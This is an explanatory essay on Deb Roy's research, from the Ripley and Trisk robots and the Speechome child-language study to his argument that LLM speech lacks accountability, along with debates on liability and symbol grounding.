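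Another objection to the theory is that people designed the schemas, and so still described the world to the machine. Roy replies that grounding concerns how a particular belief arises and how the robot checks it, regardless of who designed the belief's format. This is a good answer for the belief that there is a cup on the left, which Ripley formed and could correct by itself. It is weaker for the concept of a cup, because Ripley could revise only details of it, such as colour and size.

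### Three facets of meaning

The 2007 chapter divides meaning into three facets, using the remark "This coffee is cold" as an example. Its referential meaning is what it is about, the temperature of the liquid in one particular cup. Its functional meaning is what the speaker is trying to achieve, perhaps to get hot coffee. Its connotative meaning is what the words evoke, such as pleasure in someone who likes coffee or disgust in someone who does not.

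In Ripley, an utterance's functional meaning was determined by which part of memory it changed. A description changed the mental model, and a request changed the robot's drives, the standing motives that compete to control it. In *A Habit System for an Interactive Robot*, Hsiao and Roy (2005) describe three main drives: keeping the motors cool, keeping the mental model up to date (which they call curiosity) and responding to speech. Each drive has an urgency between 0 and 1, and the most urgent one controls the robot.

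The urgency of looking at a part of the table is 1 − e^(−t/120), where *t* is the number of seconds since Ripley last looked there. A new request has a fixed urgency of 0.8. By this formula, looking at a part of the table that Ripley had not checked for about 193 seconds would outrank a new request. When a request was outranked, Ripley replied "Ask again later". When the motors grew too hot, Ripley lay down on the table and cut their power. Roy reports that the group had burned out motors before adding this drive and lost none afterwards.

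Roy uses the drives to explain connotation. The word "heavy" helps Ripley find the object a person wants, but heavy objects also heat its motors and often slip, so Roy calls the word "bittersweet" for Ripley. He bases this on an analysis of the robot's design and reports no test of it. One reviewer found little justification for his claim that anything that interprets language must have goals of its own. Roy answered that schemas are made of possible actions, so every belief involves the agent's interests. Ripley's beliefs do involve its interests because Roy designed it that way, but this does not show that all meaning depends on goals.

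Ripley's drives also show how little it had of the social side of language. A person's words were one more source of urgency, alongside motor heat. In a 2006 NHPR radio report, *The Inner World of Ripley the Robot*, Roy said that "language is inherently a social activity" and that vocabulary and grammar were only the surface. He explained that conversation depends on guessing what other people believe and why they say what they do. According to the report, Ripley had no true theory of mind. It could calculate what a person saw from across the table, but not what the person wanted or believed.

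### Trisk and the robots that followed

Another reviewer of the 2007 chapter compared Ripley's tabletop to the toy worlds of early artificial intelligence. The best known of these was SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's simulated robot, which discussed and moved blocks that existed only as symbols. Roy answered that physical objects bring error and ambiguity, which never arise when a program receives a perfect description. He is right about that difference, but his answer does not address the reviewer's point about the small number of goals, objects and speakers. Roy also confirmed that Ripley could use only the schemas its programmers had supplied, so it could fill in a new colour or shape but not form a new kind of concept.

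The group's next robot, Trisk, had a larger arm and a three-fingered hand. Hsiao, Tellex and colleagues write in *Object schemas for grounding language in a responsive robot* that a failed action had no effect on Ripley's decisions beyond a simple retry. Trisk ran many small processes at once for each object, tracking it by sight and touch and estimating which actions were likely to work.

In the main example, a person says "Group the green block and the red apple", and Trisk reaches for the apple. The person adds "The red apple is heavy". Trisk's records show that lifting heavy things often fails, so it switches to moving the block. When its wrist bumps into the block, Trisk pulls its arm back, uses the point of contact to correct its estimate of the block's position, and completes the task. The word "heavy" can therefore change the robot's actions as well as pick out an object.

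Hsiao and colleagues describe this sequence but give no success rates. They think their most serious limitation is that people still built every schema by hand, which forced them to arrange the robot's surroundings to suit its programming.

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on text and images from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks. They don't write a schema for "cup" or a procedure for "pick up". These robots can handle a far wider range of objects and instructions than Ripley or Trisk could.

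This counts against part of what Roy expected in 2005. He thought that grounded systems would need machine learning to grow, but that without suitable built-in structure the task would be "hopelessly out of reach" of learning from data alone. The newer robots manage with much less hand-built structure than he had in mind, but they do not start from raw sensation. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they move an arm. Roy expected language to be built on perception and action, whereas these robots largely acquire language first. They also lack a guarantee that researchers can inspect what they represent. A researcher could open Ripley's mental model and see that it contained a blue object on the left that the robot had never seen, but a network trained end to end need not contain any such readable record.

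## How large language models changed Roy's account of meaning

While his group was still building robots, Roy began the Human Speechome Project, which recorded his son's life at home from birth to age three. He later cited both watching his son grow and the release of ChatGPT as reasons for changing his mind about what meaning requires.

### One child's first words

The project came out of Roy's dissatisfaction with CELL and the robot that used it. In *New Horizons in the Study of Child Language Acquisition* (2009), Roy pointed out that the robot could never have learned how "ball" differs from "round", because both words would attach to the same category of shape. Many of a toddler's most frequent words, such as "no", "uh-oh" and "that", do not name anything a camera could pick out. The test data were also limited, because the mothers had played with toys in a laboratory, while play takes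 up only a small part of life at home, and a day or two of recordings cannot show a vocabulary developing.

The totals usually given for the home recordings count each hour once for every device that was running. When the project began, MIT News expected some 400,000 hours over three years, and by 2009 Roy counted about 90,000 hours of video and 140,000 of audio. The audio covers about 10,000 hours of household life when divided among the 14 microphones. This is still far denser than earlier studies, which typically observed a child every few weeks or months. When Roy's son was between 9 and 24 months old, the system recorded on 444 of 488 days, for an average of 9.6 hours a day.

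Speech recognition software got more than three-quarters of the words in these recordings wrong, so people had to transcribe them. Roy's group wrote a program that found the speech and cut it into short pieces, which let people transcribe four to six times faster than with other tools. The transcripts for this period came to about 8 million words.

Roy, Frank and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting the birth of a spoken word*, used the Speechome recordings to investigate why the child said some words months before others. The lead author was Brandon Roy; Deb Roy conceived and supervised the Speechome project. They identified the child's first use of 679 words, starting with "mama" at nine months. A baby form counted if its meaning was clear, as with "gaga" for "water". They then measured how caregivers had used each word up to the child's first use of it.

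| Property of the word in caregivers' speech | Correlation with age of first use |
|---|---|
| Concentration in particular places | −0.40 |
| Concentration at particular times of day | −0.34 |
| Concentration in particular topics | −0.28 |
| Number of speech sounds in the word | 0.25 |
| Average length of the sentences containing it | 0.19 |
| Frequency | −0.18 |

A negative correlation means that the child tended to say words with more of that property earlier. To measure concentration in space, the researchers compared where people were moving when a caregiver said a particular word with where they were moving when caregivers spoke in general. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

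D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the word's uses that belong to place *i*, and qᵢ is the same share for all speech. If a word is spread across places in the same way as speech overall, every ratio is 1 and the total is 0. Suppose half of all talk in a house happens in the kitchen. A word like "spoon" scores 0.53 bits if 90 per cent of caregivers' uses of it occur there, while "with" scores 0.007 bits if 55 per cent do.

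In the actual calculation, the researchers divided the camera images into 487 small regions and recorded which ones had movement within five seconds of each use of a word. They did the same for the hours of the day and for 25 topics of conversation, which software derived from words that tended to occur in the same ten minutes. Rare words score high partly by chance, so the researchers statistically removed the effect of word frequency.

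Frequency helped predict when the child would say a noun but made essentially no difference for verbs and adjectives, while concentration mattered for both groups. The measures also reflected recognisable routines. Caregivers said "diaper" in one spot at all hours, and "breakfast" all over the house at one time of day. Roy and colleagues took the results as support for the psychologist Jerome Bruner's view that children work out what words mean during familiar activities such as meals and peekaboo.

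The effects are moderate. Concentration in space alone accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation in when words appeared (the square of 0.40), compared with about 3 per cent for frequency. Roy and colleagues stress that they studied one child and that correlations cannot establish a cause. For example, caregivers may have used some words in fixed routines because those words were easy for the child.

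The study is weaker evidence for CELL's kind of learning than it might seem. The cameras registered where people were moving but not what a word referred to, so the results concern activities more than objects. The measure of topics came entirely from transcripts, yet the three measures of concentration correlated with one another at 0.50 to 0.57. Some of the structure of the child's day could therefore be recovered from words alone, which makes it a little less surprising that a program trained on text could learn so much about the world.

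### What ChatGPT unsettled

Roy had left word learning for other work well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. According to his MIT profile, he co-founded a company that analysed how people discussed television on social media, sold it to Twitter in 2013 and spent four years as Twitter's chief media scientist. He also co-founded Cortico, a nonprofit that runs a platform for public conversations. In an early 2023 article on ChatGPT, Roy wrote that Microsoft's new search engine offered a glimpse of a machine that seemed "truly social", or more accurately "socially deranged".

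In his interview with Dizikes in October 2026, Roy said that ChatGPT had changed both how much the model knew and how people could interact with it. He joked that his own doctoral work had been on "Puny Language Models". He became obsessed with finding the limits of what ChatGPT could do, but could not find them. This was awkward for him because his case for tenure had rested on the need for a body and life experience. He went back to the philosophy of artificial intelligence to look for what fundamentally separates such a system from a person.

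ChatGPT made it hard to defend Roy's 2002 argument that machines could not scale in human-like ways without grounding. A system that had learned mostly from text could now discuss hammers, cups and cold coffee far better than Ripley ever could. This did not strictly refute Roy's old belief that understanding words requires grounding. He could have kept it by saying that the program uses words well without understanding them, which is roughly Harnad's position, though anything it still lacked was not obvious from its conversation.

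### The argument of *Words Without Consequence*

Roy set out a new account of meaning in *The Atlantic* on 15 February 2026. He begins by rejecting the dismissal of LLMs as "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2021 for programs that string words together by probability, without reference to what the words mean. He thinks the phrase no longer describes systems that use language so competently. He also writes that grounding, his own earlier theory, captures only "a thin slice of meaning".

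The claim about grounding is closer to Roy's earlier work than it sounds. He had said in 2006 that language was inherently social, and his 2007 chapter treated what a remark refers to as one of three facets of its meaning. But his robots had dealt mostly with reference, because cameras and grippers could supply that part. A person who says "I promise to bring you a hot coffee" refers to a drink and also takes on an obligation, which could not be detected by measuring the drink.

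Roy then adds a second condition. Meaningful speech requires accountability as well as competence with language, so somebody has to stand behind the words and bear their consequences. A person who breaks a promise may lose a friend's trust, a job or a lawsuit. According to the essay, as quoted by MIT News, social sanction, legal penalty and loss of reputation all presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse" by what it says. Roy finds "no such locus" in an LLM. The model can produce the sentence "I'm so sorry, I won't do that again", but it has no friendship, job or reputation of its own to lose if it does the same thing a minute later.

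Roy describes the result using the work of the philosopher J. L. Austin, who in the 1950s classified the ways speech acts go wrong. In a misfire, the act does not take place. If a passer-by smashes a bottle on a ship and announces its name, the ship is not renamed, because the passer-by had no authority to name it. In an abuse, the act takes place but is hollow. Someone who says "I promise" without intending to follow through has still made a promise, and other people can complain if it is broken. Roy classes the apologies and promises of LLMs as abuses. In the words of his MIT profile, LLM speech is "behaviorally fluent but morally empty". He thinks it erodes the dignity and accountability that make human language meaningful.

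Classifying an LLM's promise as an "abuse" is open to question. For Austin, an insincere promise is still a promise because it binds the person who made it. If Roy is right that an LLM has nothing to lose and so cannot be bound, its promise looks more like a misfire, as when the passer-by's naming of the ship failed because the wrong party attempted it. "Abuse" better describes the listener's side, since the user may well act as though someone had made a promise, but Roy's premise about accountability makes it doubtful that anyone did.

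His argument also applies more strongly to some kinds of speech than to others. A promise is worth little if nobody is bound by it, and an apology is worth little if nobody regrets anything. A correct statement about a train time or a drug dose is useful whoever produced it. Accountability still matters there, because it gives the speaker a reason to check and the listener some redress, but a listener can also judge the source by its record, as people do with thermometers. Advice, which Roy includes among the speech that LLMs produce without consequence, lies somewhere between these cases.

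The phrase "no such locus" may describe how companies now build and deploy LLMs more than what is possible. A developer could give an AI agent a persistent identity, a public record of its commitments and a deposit that it forfeits when it breaks one. The agent would then have a future that its words could damage, at least in a limited sense. It is much harder to say whether the loss would matter to the agent, and Roy's talk of "human stakes" suggests that he would want it to matter.

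### Disclosure, liability and answerability

A chatbot that tells its users plainly that it is a machine avoids one kind of deception. On Roy's premise, though, the problem remains, because telling users that nobody is accountable for the chatbot's words does not make anybody accountable for them. The chatbot can still apologise and make promises in the first person, and a user who knows that it is a machine may still respond to the apology as an apology.

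Liability raises a harder objection for Roy, because even if an LLM has nothing to lose, the company that runs it does. A company persists over time, has money and a reputation, and can be punished by courts, so it appears to be the kind of continuous agent that Roy says consequences require. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

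Roy can fairly answer that liability compensates for damage without making anyone the speaker of the words. This reply works for remarks such as a chatbot telling a grieving user "I'll always be here for you", because no executive has made that commitment and a court is unlikely to enforce it. It does not work for factual claims, commercial promises and much advice, because people already accept that a company answers for what its staff tell customers, including sentences that no manager ever saw. The sweeping claim that nobody bears the consequences of what an LLM produces is therefore too strong. Somebody does bear them, but only in some cases and only after a legal process.

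How often they will do so in the United States is still unsettled. In September 2026 the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) held a panel in Washington on how far the First Amendment protects chatbot output as free speech, and what this means for legal liability. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do when they make a chatbot is expressive, but that this does not make everything speech. If courts protect more of a chatbot's output as speech, companies may be liable for less of it.

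Roy's own remedy, in his October 2026 essay "Who stands behind the words?" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, is to make an identifiable person answerable for every piece of text in public life, whatever its origin. He accepts that people will use AI to write. Dizikes gives the example of comment periods, in which governments invite the public to respond to a proposed policy. Officials had learned to detect mass-produced fake comments, but AI can now write ones that look real and have nobody behind them.

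Roy's centre at MIT and Cortico already apply a version of this in discussions they help run for schools, civic meetings and other groups. They use AI to find common themes in what participants say, and participants can check and override its output at each key step. A person remains responsible for every public comment. This is practical when an organiser knows who is in the room. It would be harder to require in an open online consultation, where identity checks could also discourage people with good reasons to stay anonymous. People may also put their names on comments they haven't read, although officials can then ask them about those comments.

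The remedy also fits public text better than private conversation. A citizen who submits a comment drafted by an LLM is the obvious person to answer for it, but when a chatbot apologises to someone alone at home, the only person present is the one receiving the apology. Company liability, despite its limits, may be more useful there than a rule about authorship.

### The continuing dispute over grounding

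Roy no longer treats grounding as the main issue, but many others still do. Whether LLMs understand the words they generate is still "a hotly debated issue", according to Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* (2025). The dispute is partly about how LLMs work, but much of it is about what a word needs in order to mean something.

Harnad has kept to the position he took in 1990 on the symbol grounding problem. In 2025 he argued that LLMs lack grounding entirely, because no senses or movements connect their words directly to things. ChatGPT's abilities still surprised him, and he looked to language itself for an explanation. He suggested that the models depend on human grounding, since the people who wrote their training text had learned their basic words through the senses. He also suggested that, at a sufficiently large scale, the structure of what people write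 may come to resemble the structure of what they write about. A model that has learned such a structure would have some indirect connection to the world, which makes it harder to maintain that LLMs lack grounding entirely.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend a connection of this kind in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (revised 2025). They separate the question of whether a model trained on text can refer to things in the world from whether it has senses or a body. On their view, a model's internal state can refer to something if it carries information about that thing and training shaped it to do so. They think training on human preferences can achieve this, because raters favour answers that fit the facts. Learning to predict text may also be enough in some limited domains.

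Coelho Mollo and Millière's account is closer to Roy's 2005 theory than it first appears. Roy wanted the world to be able to correct beliefs, as when Ripley's gripper closed on nothing. In their account, human raters do some of the checking that the gripper did. But raters also reward answers that merely sound right, so it is not always clear whether training has shaped a model's internal state to track the facts or what people will approve.

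Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argued in 2025 that LLM outputs are meaningless because no intentions lie behind them. If the wind traced "turn back" in the sand, a walker could read the words, but nobody would have told the walker anything. An LLM's sentences are much less accidental, since the model produces them by learning how people use English. The conventions of the language may be enough to give those sentences meaning. But if a speaker must also mean something by them, they are meaningless unless an LLM can have intentions. Roy agrees that there is no speaker in the full sense, but he does not conclude that the words mean nothing. His complaint that an LLM's promise is hollow depends on people being able to understand it as a promise.

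"Ungrounded" also fits fewer systems than it did when ChatGPT appeared, because it best describes models trained only on text, and many current models also take in images and sound. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such inputs neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Harnad considers them a step in the right direction, but distinguishes receiving pictures from acting on the things they show. Sensory input makes little difference to Roy's objection, because a model that could measure the temperature of a cup of coffee would still have nothing to lose by promising someone a hot one.
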